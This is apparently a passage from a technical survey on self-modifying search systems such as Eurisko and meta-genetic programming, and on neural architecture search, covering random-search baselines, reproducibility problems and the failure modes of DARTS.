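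In early versions of Eurisko, each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some more than a page long. The kinds of changes that had worked on AM's short definitions almost always made these heuristics useless or harmful. Over six years, Lenat divided the code among many specialized slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes then succeeded much more often. Eurisko could also add slots, and it defined about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But people had first redesigned the language in which the program made its changes.

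Eurisko's attempts to edit its own Lisp code ran into the same difficulty. Lisp has two tests for equality, a fast one called EQ and a more general one called EQUAL. Eurisko found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code, which sometimes saved time but usually introduced a bug. Lenat had better results with functions he had already divided into slots, where the program had information about the purpose and format of each piece.

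Ken Haase of MIT, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery stops unless the method that produces new concepts can also use them as inputs. AM's step from lists to numbers did not meet this condition. One of its heuristics replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, so that all lists of a given length became identical and could stand for a number. This was AM's most important advance, but the heuristic never worked again because it could recognize only a few simple relations between lists and the new objects had too little structure for it to work on. If a whole loop depended on such a step, its loop gain would be zero after the first round.

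### Operators that evolve

*Meta-Genetic Programming* (Edmonds, 2001) uses a much smaller language for changes than Lenat did. Each operator is a tree that takes two parent programs and produces a child. A leaf of the operator selects one parent and marks either its root or a random point in it. Other nodes move the mark, cut the program at the mark, or insert a marked branch of one program at the mark in the other. Half of an ordinary crossover needs only three nodes: an insertion and two leaves with random marks. An operator with a single leaf copies one parent unchanged.

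In the main experiment, 200 operators evolved alongside 600 programs. A fixed top-level set of ten hand-written operators altered the 200, nine by crossover and one by copying.

The first trials failed because the evolved operators destroyed the variation among the programs. Edmonds investigated by applying 200 random operators to 10,000 random programs. Average fitness rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved. The standard deviation of fitness fell from 0.64 to 0.58 and average maximum depth from 7 levels to 6.15, so later crossovers would have fewer different parts to combine. Operators equivalent to half a crossover lowered fitness by about 2 per cent on average but preserved variation well. Scoring operators by immediate improvement can thus reject those that preserve the variation a long search needs.

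Edmonds solved this by restricting the operator language. Operators that could cut a program reduced the standard deviation of fitness to 84 per cent of its earlier value, while those that could not left it at 101 per cent. The figures were the same for operators with and without random marks, respectively. He removed both cutting and random marks from the language. The search could still change its operators, but they had to start at the root and move a set number of steps, so they could no longer express ordinary crossover at random points.

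Edmonds also had to repair the scoring. An operator's basic score was the average ratio of fitness after a change to fitness before it. Because most changes reduce fitness, most operators that changed anything scored below 1. An operator that only copied scored exactly 1, so copying operators soon took over the population, much as H59 had gained its high Worth without contributing anything. Edmonds heavily reduced the scores of copying operators, started new operators at 1, and averaged each operator's results over three generations.

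### Evolved and fixed operators at equal cost

None of this work clearly shows that self-modification beats fixed operators with the same amount of computation. Edmonds came closest, using a problem called 4-parity, in which a program must determine whether the number of ones among four inputs is odd, using only AND, OR and NOT. The program's fitness is the number of correct answers over all 16 input combinations, less a small penalty for depth. Edmonds ran each method 14 times. The 1998 version of *Meta-Genetic Programming* had reported the same best results from six runs of each, along with running times.

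| Best run | Evolving operators | Fixed operators |
|---|---|---|
| Generations to a perfect solution | 36 | 93 |
| Evaluations | 28,800 | 55,800 |
| Running time | 1,050 minutes | 2,380 minutes |

The 28,800 evaluations appear to include the operators, since 36 generations of 600 programs and 200 operators make exactly that number. Counted this way, the best run with evolving operators used about half as many evaluations as the best with fixed operators, and less than half the time. But these are the luckiest runs of each method, and the difference between them may not match the average difference. The methods also selected parents differently. Evolving operators needed a strong ranking system to work at all, while standard genetic programming did worse with one, so Edmonds used a milder system for standard genetic programming.

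Evolving operators look less favourable in longer runs. In 1998, Edmonds thought that they avoided the gradual flattening common in genetic programming. With 14 runs of each method, Edmonds found that evolving operators improved almost steadily up to a point and then stopped, while fixed operators kept improving, but more and more slowly. Evolving operators could also insert several branches at once, which made bloat set in faster.

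Limiting program depth did not help. With a limit of ten levels, progress ended after about 30 generations, when the programs reached the limit. The operators then settled on combinations that did little more than copy. Edmonds says the method needs extra computation, is sensitive to the operator language and tends to break when conditions change. He considers standard genetic programming more robust. He also proposes removing the fixed top level and letting the operator population act on itself. He did not test this version, and doubts that the operators best at improving programs would also be best at improving operators.

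Lenat offers one informal comparison from a simulation of evolving animals. Random mutation produced almost no progress, but the animals improved quickly once Eurisko had learned which changes went together, such as thicker fur and smaller ears. He gives no figures and does not account for the effort of learning the heuristics.

*Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques* (Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo, 2017) describes a larger experiment, on numerical problems instead of programs. The experiment evolved 16 operators, each a tree that combined simple steps such as averaging two solutions or adding noise to one number. An operator became more likely to run again if it improved more solutions than it failed to improve. A child replaced its parent only if it scored at least as well, so a bad operator could waste computation but could not lower the quality of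 the population.

They compared this method with a standard genetic algorithm and with an adaptive one that changed only how often it used each simple step. The test covered 15 functions, with 50 repeats of 500 iterations each. Evolved operators did best on most of the difficult functions, which had 1,000 variables. On Rastrigin's function, where lower is better and zero is perfect, the median result with a population of 50 solutions was 1,400 for the evolved operators, 4,400 for the adaptive algorithm and 8,600 for the standard one. On several simpler functions, the adaptive algorithm matched or beat the evolved operators.

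All three methods ran for the same number of iterations, but Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo did not compare them at equal running time. They acknowledge that evolved operators take longer to apply, but argue that this matters little when scoring solutions takes most of the running time. An evolved operator can also perform several steps before the program scores the result, which may help even without evolution. A comparison with random operator trees that stay fixed would separate this effect from the effect of evolution.

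### Programs that produce their own offspring

Lee Spector removed the separate operator population. In autoconstructive evolution, a term he coined, each program contains the code that produces its offspring. Simple versions existed in Tierra and Avida, two simulations in which programs reproduce by copying their own instructions into new memory. These programs usually copy themselves exactly, and random mutation introduces changes.

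Spector's system uses Push, a language with a separate stack, or ordered store, for each type of data, including program code. A program can both solve a problem and assemble new code on the code stack, and whatever code remains there at the end becomes its offspring. Selection acts on both abilities, because a good solver that produces broken offspring soon dies out. But a program that copies itself perfectly never produces worse offspring, so selection may favour copying here, as it did among Edmonds's operators.

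Early results suggest that the ways programs produce offspring change considerably during a run. To know whether those changes help, researchers would have to run fixed operators on the same problems and count the computation each program uses to make offspring.

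## Neural architecture search and the random-search test

None of the early systems that changed their own search rules clearly beat fixed rules given the same amount of computation. In 2019, several research groups made an even simpler comparison for neural architecture search, which automates the design of a network's layout. They compared its search methods with picking architectures at random. Many of the methods did only slightly better, and some did worse.

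### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller is a small recurrent network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and uses each item as input for the next. In the image experiments, each item was a decision about one layer. The controller chose the height and width of the layer's filters (small grids of weights that detect patterns in an image), each 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and then the number of filters, which could be 24, 36, 48 or 64. That gives 64 possible layers and 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, networks of 15 layers, before counting connections that skip over layers.

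The system trained each proposed network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. It then measured accuracy on 5,000 other images and cubed it to get the reward, R. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks: a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent lifts the reward from 0.73 to 0.86. Finally, the system moved the controller's weights, θ, in the direction

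(R − b) × ∇ log P(architecture; θ)

where P is the probability that the controller gave to this sequence of choices, and b is a running average from earlier architectures. If R is above b, every choice in the sequence becomes more likely, and if R is below b, every choice becomes less likely. A good filter size and a bad one in the same network get equal credit, so the controller needs many samples to tell them apart.

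Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* gives the duration as two weeks, which comes to about 11,200 GPU-days. The best design had 39 layers and misclassified 4.47 per cent of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which cut the error to 3.65 per cent. The closest human design, a DenseNet, had an error of 3.74 per cent, and another DenseNet variant reached 3.46 per cent. People also decided where the network would shrink the image, grouped its layers into blocks of three, and tuned the learning rate after the search.

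The second task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The usual score for this task is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every step. The resulting model reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. The controller was made of LSTM cells, the standard design that the new cell was meant to replace. Zoph and Le tried the new cell in a translation system, where it helped slightly, but they did not build it into the controller.

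Zoph and Le also ran a random search on the Penn Treebank task. The controller's best model beat the best random one, and its top models were also much better on average.

### Repeated cells and evolution

Designing a whole network layer by layer on a large dataset would have taken even more computation. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and Shlens (2017) searched instead for a cell, which here means a small block of layers that people stack many times to build an image network. They ran the search on CIFAR-10 as a proxy for ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then stacked more copies of the cell to classify ImageNet. The resulting network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28 per cent less computation.

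A cell-based search space is much smaller, and people choose the rules that define it. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) lists some of these rules. Every cell takes its input from the two cells before it and contains five nodes, and each node combines exactly two earlier outputs.

Other researchers kept similar cells and replaced the controller with evolution. The evolved AmoebaNet-B reached an average error of 2.55 per cent on CIFAR-10 after 3,150 GPU-days, while a NASNet, from the controller-based search of Zoph and colleagues, reached 2.65 per cent after 2,000. In 2018, ENAS cut the computing time for a search to about half a GPU-day by weight sharing, which scores all candidates with one common set of weights. DARTS, which adjusts the architecture by gradient descent, followed with a similar reduction. These searches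 needed so little computing time that academic groups could repeat them.

### Random search with early stopping

Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar suspected that earlier comparisons had made random search look worse than it was. The ENAS researchers had compared their method with a single random architecture, and the DARTS researchers had compared theirs with 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and used a general-purpose method, ASHA, to stop unpromising candidates early.

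ASHA trains each random architecture for one epoch, then trains the best quarter to 4 epochs, the best quarter of those to 16, and so on, up to a limit of 300. If it started with 256 architectures, 64 would reach 4 epochs, 16 would reach 16, 4 would reach 64 and one would reach 256. If training resumes where it stopped, this takes 1,024 epochs in total, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 architectures for 256 epochs each. In the real experiments, ASHA evaluated more than 300 architectures in 2 GPU-days on Penn Treebank and more than 700 in 9 GPU-days on CIFAR-10.

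| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, average (%) | CIFAR-10 error, best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | – | 2.89 |
| Random search, early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
| Random search, weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 | 2.71 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 | 2.62 |

Random search with early stopping thus roughly matched ENAS on both tasks. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less certain, because random search's 2.85 per cent is the best of ten training runs of the same architecture. Those runs averaged 3.03 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and the best of ten such runs should fall about 0.20 below the average by chance alone. ENAS has a single published figure and no average, so the effect of chance on its result is unknown.

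Li and Talwalkar acknowledge that DARTS still beat random search with early stopping, but they dispute the size of its lead. In the DARTS researchers' comparison, random search trailed by 3.7 points of perplexity and 0.53 points of error. Random search with early stopping trailed the published DARTS results by only 0.7 and 0.27 points, which removed about four-fifths of the perplexity gap and half of the error gap.

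Li and Talwalkar's second method trained one set of shared weights on random architectures, used those weights to score thousands more, and kept the best. On Penn Treebank, it beat DARTS in the first run with a score of 55.5, but scored 56.5 in a repeat with new random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). On CIFAR-10, six runs gave average errors between 2.85 and 3.00 per cent. Li and Talwalkar had also used test error to choose among settings and trials on CIFAR-10, so these results may contain some selection bias of their own.

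Early stopping can misrank architectures, and this affects many searches. Li and Talwalkar retrained four architectures that DARTS had found. The one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest error after 600.

### Twelve papers that nobody could repeat exactly

The same study examined 12 papers that introduced new architecture-search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. To repeat a result exactly, a reader needs the code for the search, the code for the final evaluation, the random seeds, and a record of any tuning in between. None of the papers supplied the seeds, so none met this standard. Six came with both kinds of code, one with only the evaluation code, and five with neither.

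Results with missing seeds can still be correct, so Li and Talwalkar also checked whether independent runs gave similar results. Their DARTS reruns came close to the published scores, with a perplexity of 55.9 on Penn Treebank against the published 55.7, and an error rate of 2.78 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 2.76. They could not reproduce the published ENAS perplexity of 56.3 with the released code and architecture, and the same architecture scored 58.6 when the DARTS researchers trained it with their own code. Even with these cheaper methods, the study's experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

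### What the search space and the training recipe contributed

Random search is a form of search because it scores many candidates and keeps the best. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes it from random sampling, which returns one randomly drawn architecture without scoring any, so a method that cannot beat random sampling has gained nothing from searching.

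Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, applied this harsher test to ENAS, DARTS and NAO, a method that predicts how well untested architectures will perform. They ran each search ten times and compared the results with random architectures trained the same way. On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1. ENAS did slightly better (59.9), while DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) did worse. On CIFAR-10, all three beat random sampling, but by less than half a point of accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods perform about as well as random sampling, although their own statistical tests suggest that the small leads of ENAS and NAO on CIFAR-10 were not due to chance.

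Either the search spaces contained nothing much better, or the methods failed to find it. Yu and colleagues tested these explanations on NASBench-101, a public dataset that lists the true accuracy of 423,624 small image networks. The best network reaches 95.06 per cent, but the best that any of the three methods found in ten runs reached 93.33 per cent. The top ENAS result ranked 96,939th, and the best of ten random picks would beat it 93 per cent of the time. The main cause was weight sharing, which ranked candidates badly. The ENAS controller can search well if its scores are reliable. When it received the accuracies of separately trained networks instead, its best result had a 90 per cent chance of beating the best of ten random picks.

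Architectures in the most popular search space, DARTS, also differed little in accuracy. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 random architectures from this space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies averaged 97.03 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 96.18 to 97.56. Even a perfect search of that sample would therefore gain only about half a point over the average architecture. Some of that gain would be luck, because retraining an architecture with a different seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 architectures this way, about a quarter of all pairs swapped places in the ranking.

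Roughly one in five or six of these random architectures would match DARTS's published average accuracy of 97.24 per cent. Li and Talwalkar's early-stopping winner, at 96.97 per cent, would fall slightly below their average. The groups used different code, so neither comparison is exact, and differences in code may matter as much as differences in search method.

To compare methods with different search spaces, Yang and colleagues tested eight of them on five image datasets. They trained eight searched architectures and eight random ones from each method's own space in the same way, and calculated

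relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy.

In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures did worse than the random ones. Only PDARTS did better than the random architectures on all five datasets, by 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that results varied more outside CIFAR-10 because researchers had tuned most of the methods on that dataset. None of the methods' published compute figures included the time spent on this tuning.

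The training recipe affected accuracy more than the architecture search did. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them with ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one that combined longer training, wider layers and several ways of distorting the images. Accuracy differed by more than 3 percentage points between the plainest and most elaborate recipes, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the best recipe, one of the eight random architectures reached 98.15 per cent, 0.25 points below the best published result at the time. Researchers who introduce a new search method and a better recipe together can easily credit the search with the recipe's gain.

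Xie and colleagues went further and replaced the usual cells with random wiring. They generated graphs of 32 nodes, gave every node the same operation, and linked several graphs into a network. Their best generator places the nodes in a ring, connects each to its nearest neighbours, and then redirects most of the connections to random nodes. Five such networks averaged 74.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. With similar amounts of computation, the first NASNet reached 74.0 per cent, DARTS 73.1 and the best AmoebaNet 75.7. Among much larger networks, those found by search scored 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than the randomly wired ones, but used about 50 per cent more computation.

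Randomly wired networks still depended on human choices. Networks from the same generator typically differed in accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but average accuracy varied by about 3 points between generators. Xie and colleagues chose the generators and tried several settings for each. They argue that architecture search had not automated network design, because people still designed the process that generates the networks.

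Biderman and Scheirer (2020), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, conclude from such studies that architecture search "by and large does not work". They also found that more than three-quarters of the 144 papers that had cited Xie and colleagues by then cited the random networks as an example of successful architecture search. Their complaint about citations is fair, but their general conclusion is too strong. It applies better to weight-sharing searches in narrow spaces than to searches that score architectures reliably.

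### Searching under a time limit

Some searches did beat random choice. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) tested architectures that label every pixel in an image, comparing 20 from a trained controller with 20 random ones. The controller's architectures scored higher after both the short training used in the search and longer training. The short-training scores also predicted the longer-training scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 for the controller's architectures and 0.90 for the random ones (1 would mean identical rankings). *Neural Architecture Search* notes that random search is often strong but can do poorly in large search spaces.

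Search also has more to offer when accuracy is not the only goal. A phone app may need an answer within 80 milliseconds, and the fastest arrangement of layers depends on the phone's processor. Hardware-aware search therefore includes running time, or latency, in the score. One possible score is

accuracy × (latency / target latency)^(−0.07).

With a target of 80 milliseconds, a network that is 75 per cent accurate and takes 80 milliseconds scores 0.750. A network that is 76 per cent accurate but takes 100 milliseconds scores 0.748, so the search ranks the faster network higher. People find this trade-off hard to make by hand because they would have to repeat the work for every device.

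A fair random baseline must meet the same latency limit as the search method it is compared with. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) describes TuNAS, a weight-sharing search for mobile image networks, and compares it with random networks whose latency is within 1 millisecond of the target. Training 15 to 30 random networks takes about as much compute as one TuNAS search. In experiments with progressively larger search spaces, TuNAS did substantially better than random search on some realistic tasks, though its advantage depended on the task.

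Some hardware-aware designs went into practical use. *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, an undated personal essay, gives the phone network MobileNetV3 as an example. Comparisons like the one with TuNAS are still necessary, because deployment shows only that a network was good enough to use, not that a random search under the same time limit would have failed.

### Where architecture search is used now

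Architecture search lost much of its original use when Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, spread to image tasks. *Rethink the Future of AutoML* gives two reasons: Transformers have a largely fixed layout with only a few settings to tune, and training even one candidate at full scale takes a great deal of compute. According to the essay, the method is likely to remain in use on small devices with strict limits. Some researchers have searched for better Transformers, but their searches could vary the layout much less than early image searches could.

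Wang and Jiao (2026) write in *Drs.NAS* that Meta and other operators of very large data centres use architecture search in production for recommendation systems, which choose the posts, products and advertisements that people see. Recommendation models have accounted for more than 70 per cent of the computing that Meta's data centres use to run AI models, so a small reduction in computing per prediction saves a lot in total. Engineers also repeat the search regularly, because the models that a new design must beat keep improving.

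Earlier searches for recommendation models took between 5 and 18 GPU-hours. Wang and Jiao's search takes about a minute and a half on an ordinary processor because it trains no candidates. It scores the building blocks with seven quick measurements on an untrained network, such as the number of weights and the size of the gradients. Wang and Jiao combine seven measurements because previous studies had found that no single one predicts performance reliably across tasks. They compared the resulting models with those from four earlier search methods on three standard datasets, measuring how likely each model was to rank a randomly chosen positive example, such as an advertisement that someone clicked, above a negative one. The new models scored highest on two datasets and second on the third, and were on average about 35 times smaller than models from earlier searches.

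## DARTS: architectures that score well in search and fail when trained

DARTS usually performed slightly better or slightly worse than random search. On some other search spaces it did far worse, returning networks that learned poorly even though the score it was optimizing kept improving. That score measures a blend of many architectures, but people use only one of them.

### A network that blends its candidates

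Earlier searches picked one operation for each position in a network and had to try another to see if it was better. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) ran all the candidate operations at once and used gradient descent to adjust how much each contributed.

Their cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes. Each node adds up what it receives from the inputs and all earlier nodes, which makes 14 connections. Every connection has eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution (layers of trainable filters), two kinds of pooling, which summarize small patches of the image, a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. During the search, each connection applies a mixed operation:

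mixed(x) = Σ p_o × o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′)

Here o(x) is the output of operation o, and α_o is its architecture parameter. A softmax turns the architecture parameters into positive shares p_o that add up to 1. Every α starts at zero, so every operation starts with a share of 1/8. The network stacks copies of two cells, an ordinary one and one that shrinks the image, so the search sets only 2 × 14 × 8 = 224 architecture parameters.

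The mixed network contains every candidate architecture, and all of them use the same filters, which makes DARTS a form of weight sharing. The inner loop adjusts the weights w to reduce the training loss L_train, and the outer loop adjusts α to reduce the validation loss L_val. Instead of training w to the end for every α, DARTS alternates between single steps of the two loops. It adjusts w on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and α on the other half. Before each change to α, it estimates w*(α), the best weights for the current α, by looking one training step ahead:

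w*(α) ≈ w − ξ ∇_w L_train(w, α)

A faster version sets ξ to zero, as if the current weights were already the best ones. Liu and colleagues show how this can fail with a toy problem in which L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. For any α, the training loss is lowest at w = α, which makes the validation loss (α − 1)², so the right answer is α = 1. The faster version treats w as fixed when it changes α, so its gradient is w − 2 and it settles at w = α = 2, where the validation loss is 1 instead of 0. With ξ = 0.5, the look-ahead step lands exactly on w = α and the search finds the right answer. On CIFAR-10, the faster version's architecture had an average test error of 3.00 per cent, against 2.76 per cent with the look-ahead.

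The search needed separate data for α and w. When the researchers adjusted both on the same images, the error rose to 3.56 per cent in one variant and 4.16 per cent in another, both worse than the random baseline's 3.29 per cent.

### What the final step discards

After 50 epochs of search, DARTS turns the mixture into an ordinary architecture. For each node, it keeps the two non-zero operations with the largest shares, each from a different earlier node. That leaves 8 of the cell's 98 non-zero operations. It then discards the trained weights, stacks 20 cells instead of the 8 used in the search, and trains the new network from scratch for 600 epochs. In 2026, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* still describes such searches as ending with the highest-weighted operation on each connection.

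Even if the mixture works perfectly, its strongest operation may be useless alone. For example, a connection might have three operations, take single numbers instead of images, and need to output the absolute value of its input. Convolution A doubles positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones, while convolution B outputs 0 for positive inputs and six times the absolute value of negative ones.

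| Operation | Share | Output for 4 | Output for −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connection | 0.50 | 4 | −4 |
| Convolution A | 0.25 | 8 | 0 |
| Convolution B | 0.25 | 0 | 24 |
| Mixture | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |

The mixture is right for both inputs. The final step keeps only the skip connection, which is wrong by 8 for the negative input, and retraining cannot help because a skip connection has no weights. Either convolution would have been a better choice, since retraining could make it exactly right for one input and wrong by only 4 for the other. More validation images would reduce selection bias, but they would not fix this problem, because the score is already accurate for the mixture, which the final step discards.

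In real mixtures, the shares can be even closer together. *Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) lists the final shares on one connection as 0.174, 0.170, 0.176, 0.112, 0.116, 0.132 and 0.118. Keeping only the largest discards 82 per cent of the mixture, and its lead over the runner-up is only 0.002. Liu and colleagues had warned of this mismatch and suggested gradually sharpening the softmax so that one operation dominates before the search ends.

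Even when one operation has by far the largest share on a connection, it may not be the best choice. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) measured an operation's strength by the accuracy of the shared network when that operation was the only one left on its connection. The operations with the largest shares were not reliably the strongest by this measure.

### Cells full of skip connections

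Long searches tend to fill the cell with skip connections. In *DARTS+*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained the architectures that DARTS favoured at different points in the search, on CIFAR-10 and two harder image datasets. After a certain epoch, the number of skip connections rose and accuracy fell. They called this the collapse of DARTS. Changing the learning rate, the split of the data or the amount of regularization only delayed it.

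In four CIFAR-10 runs by Chu and colleagues, skip connections began to accumulate after about 20 epochs, and in the worst run they made up five of the eight operations in a cell. On ImageNet, DARTS chose skip connections for 11 of the 19 adjustable layers. The resulting network was 66.4 per cent accurate, while Chu and colleagues' own method found one in the same search space that was 75.6 per cent accurate.

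*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) reports the most extreme case. Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 cells in a small search space so that anyone could look up the true result of a search. In every run, DARTS made every connection in the cell a skip connection. Only the fixed layers around the cells could still learn, and the network reached 54.30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best cell reaches 94.37 per cent, and random search averaged 93.70 per cent over 500 runs. Dong and Yang caution that they used settings chosen for the original DARTS space, which may not suit theirs. A later rerun in *DARTS without a Validation Set* (Fil, Ru and colleagues, 2021) averaged 65.38 per cent, which is still a collapse. In another benchmark, whose cells contain no skip connections, the same group's DARTS runs reached 93.35 per cent.

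Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed most directly that the architectures DARTS chooses can get worse without the search score getting worse. They built a space of only 81 architectures and trained every one. DARTS came close to the best of them, but from about epoch 40 its choices got worse, while the validation error of the shared network did not. They also tried four larger spaces, three of which were the original space with some operations removed. In those three, DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. In the fourth, each connection could be either a convolution or random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations. The search itself showed no sign of these failures, which became visible only when the researchers trained the chosen architectures separately.

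### Why skip connections take over

Skip connections help deep networks train. Gradients travel backwards from the last layer to the first, and each layer multiplies them by its slope. If the slopes are small, little of the gradient reaches the early layers. A skip connection with coefficient β around a layer adds β to that layer's factor. If the slopes are zero, ten layers with β = 0.5 shrink the gradient to about a thousandth of its original size, while ten with β = 1 leave it unchanged.

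Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested in *DARTS-* whether training increases this coefficient. They made β trainable in ResNet50, a standard image network built with skip connections, and started it at 0, 0.5 or 1. In all three cases it moved towards 1 within about 40 epochs. In DARTS, a skip connection's share plays the same role as β, but it also helps determine whether the final network includes that connection. A large share may therefore mean only that the shared network was hard to train.

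The softmax makes this worse because one operation's share can grow only if others shrink. A skip connection and a convolution on the same connection work well together, but the final step keeps only one of them. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* adds that operations without weights have an early advantage, since their outputs are consistent from the beginning while the convolutions are still untrained.

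If this explanation is right, supplying the training benefit another way should prevent the collapse. *DARTS-* gives every connection a second skip connection, outside the competition, and reduces its strength from 1 to 0 over the search. The average error fell from 2.91 to 2.63 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 20.58 to 17.51 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. *Fair DARTS* removes the competition instead. Each operation gets its own switch between 0 and 1, an extra loss term pushes each switch towards 0 or 1, and the final network keeps the operations whose switches pass a threshold. Seven searches on CIFAR-10 produced networks with an average accuracy of 97.46 per cent.

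Liang and colleagues blame overfitting. In their searches, the shared network's training accuracy reached 99 per cent, but its validation accuracy was only 88 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 60 per cent on CIFAR-100. They argue that features from the last cells then suit the validation images less well than features from earlier cells, so the last cells do better by passing the earlier features through with skip connections. Because all ordinary cells share one design, the skip connections spread to the whole network. When they gave each stage of the network its own cell, the early cells kept their convolutions and the last ones filled with skip connections, as this account predicts.

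Fil and colleagues doubt that faster training explains why DARTS selects skip connections. They adjusted α to reduce the sum of the training losses over 100 steps, which rewards fast training more directly than DARTS does. If the explanation were right, the search should have chosen more skip connections, but it chose none with 8 cells and a moderate number with 20. They suggest that the search selects skip connections because these smooth the loss surface of deep networks. Their method raised accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 from 65.38 to 92.66 per cent. On the benchmark without skip connections, it reached 87.87 per cent, which was worse than DARTS, because it chose cells that were too deep.

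These accounts overlap, and the successful remedies support the idea that skip connections help the shared network more than the final one. None of the accounts explains why the search chose random noise, which neither helps gradients flow nor passes features on. The difference in depth between the search and final networks also seems to matter less than expected. In one study, searching with 20 cells instead of 8 reduced the error of the less compute-intensive version of DARTS from 3.00 to 2.89 per cent. In another, the same change made the full version slightly worse, but the deeper network had to be narrower to fit in memory.

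### Curvature as a warning signal

The simplest way to avoid the collapse is to limit the number of skip connections. Liang and colleagues stop the search as soon as an ordinary cell contains two, and report errors as low as 2.32 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14.87 per cent on CIFAR-100. But the limit of two relies on prior knowledge of what good cells in this space look like. Dong and Yang ask users of their benchmark not to restrict particular operations, since a rule fitted to known answers may fail elsewhere.

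Zela and colleagues looked for a signal that did not depend on the type of operation. They measured how sharply the validation loss curves as the architecture parameters change. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix, the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. Near a minimum, a step of length d raises the loss by at most about

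½ λ d²

so the same step can do three times as much damage if λ is three times as large. The final step of DARTS is just such a move, from a blend to a single operation per connection. It is a large move, which makes the formula a rough guide, but the measurements agreed with it: when λ was low, reducing the mixture to an architecture never caused a large drop in accuracy. Across 24 architectures from one search space, λ and the test error after full training had a correlation of 0.87.

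An ordinary early-stopping rule would wait for the validation loss to rise, which is no use here because the search minimizes that loss directly. Zela and colleagues stop when λ rises too fast. They average it over five epochs and compare the result with the average five epochs earlier:

stop if λ(five epochs ago) / λ(now) < 0.75

For example, if λ has risen from 0.30 to 0.41, the ratio is 0.73, and the search returns the architecture from five epochs earlier. The rule lowered the average test error in all 12 combinations of four search spaces and three datasets. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

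| Choices for each connection | CIFAR-10 error, DARTS (%) | CIFAR-10 error, early stop (%) | SVHN error, DARTS (%) | SVHN error, early stop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 4.66 | 3.05 | 9.88 | 2.80 |
| Convolution, skip | 4.42 | 3.41 | 3.69 | 2.68 |
| Convolution, skip, zero | 4.12 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 2.78 |
| Convolution, noise | 6.95 | 4.17 | 2.90 | 2.55 |

Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some gains are smaller than the variation between runs. In the third space on CIFAR-10, the error fell by 0.41 points, but the early-stopped runs had a standard deviation of 1.14.

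Stronger regularization during the search, such as distorting the images or penalizing large weights, also kept λ low and often worked better than early stopping. Zela and colleagues recommend running four searches with different amounts of regularization, then using a short training run to choose among the four results. In the original DARTS search space, this procedure did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed DARTS, but it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58 to 18.01 per cent.

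In one of their experiments, the search score was misleading. The task was to estimate how far each point shifts between two views of a scene, and the researchers varied how strongly they distorted the images during the search. The setting with the best search score, an average error of 3.28, produced a network with a test error of 3.37. The setting with the worst search score, 7.45, produced the best network, with a test error of 2.33.

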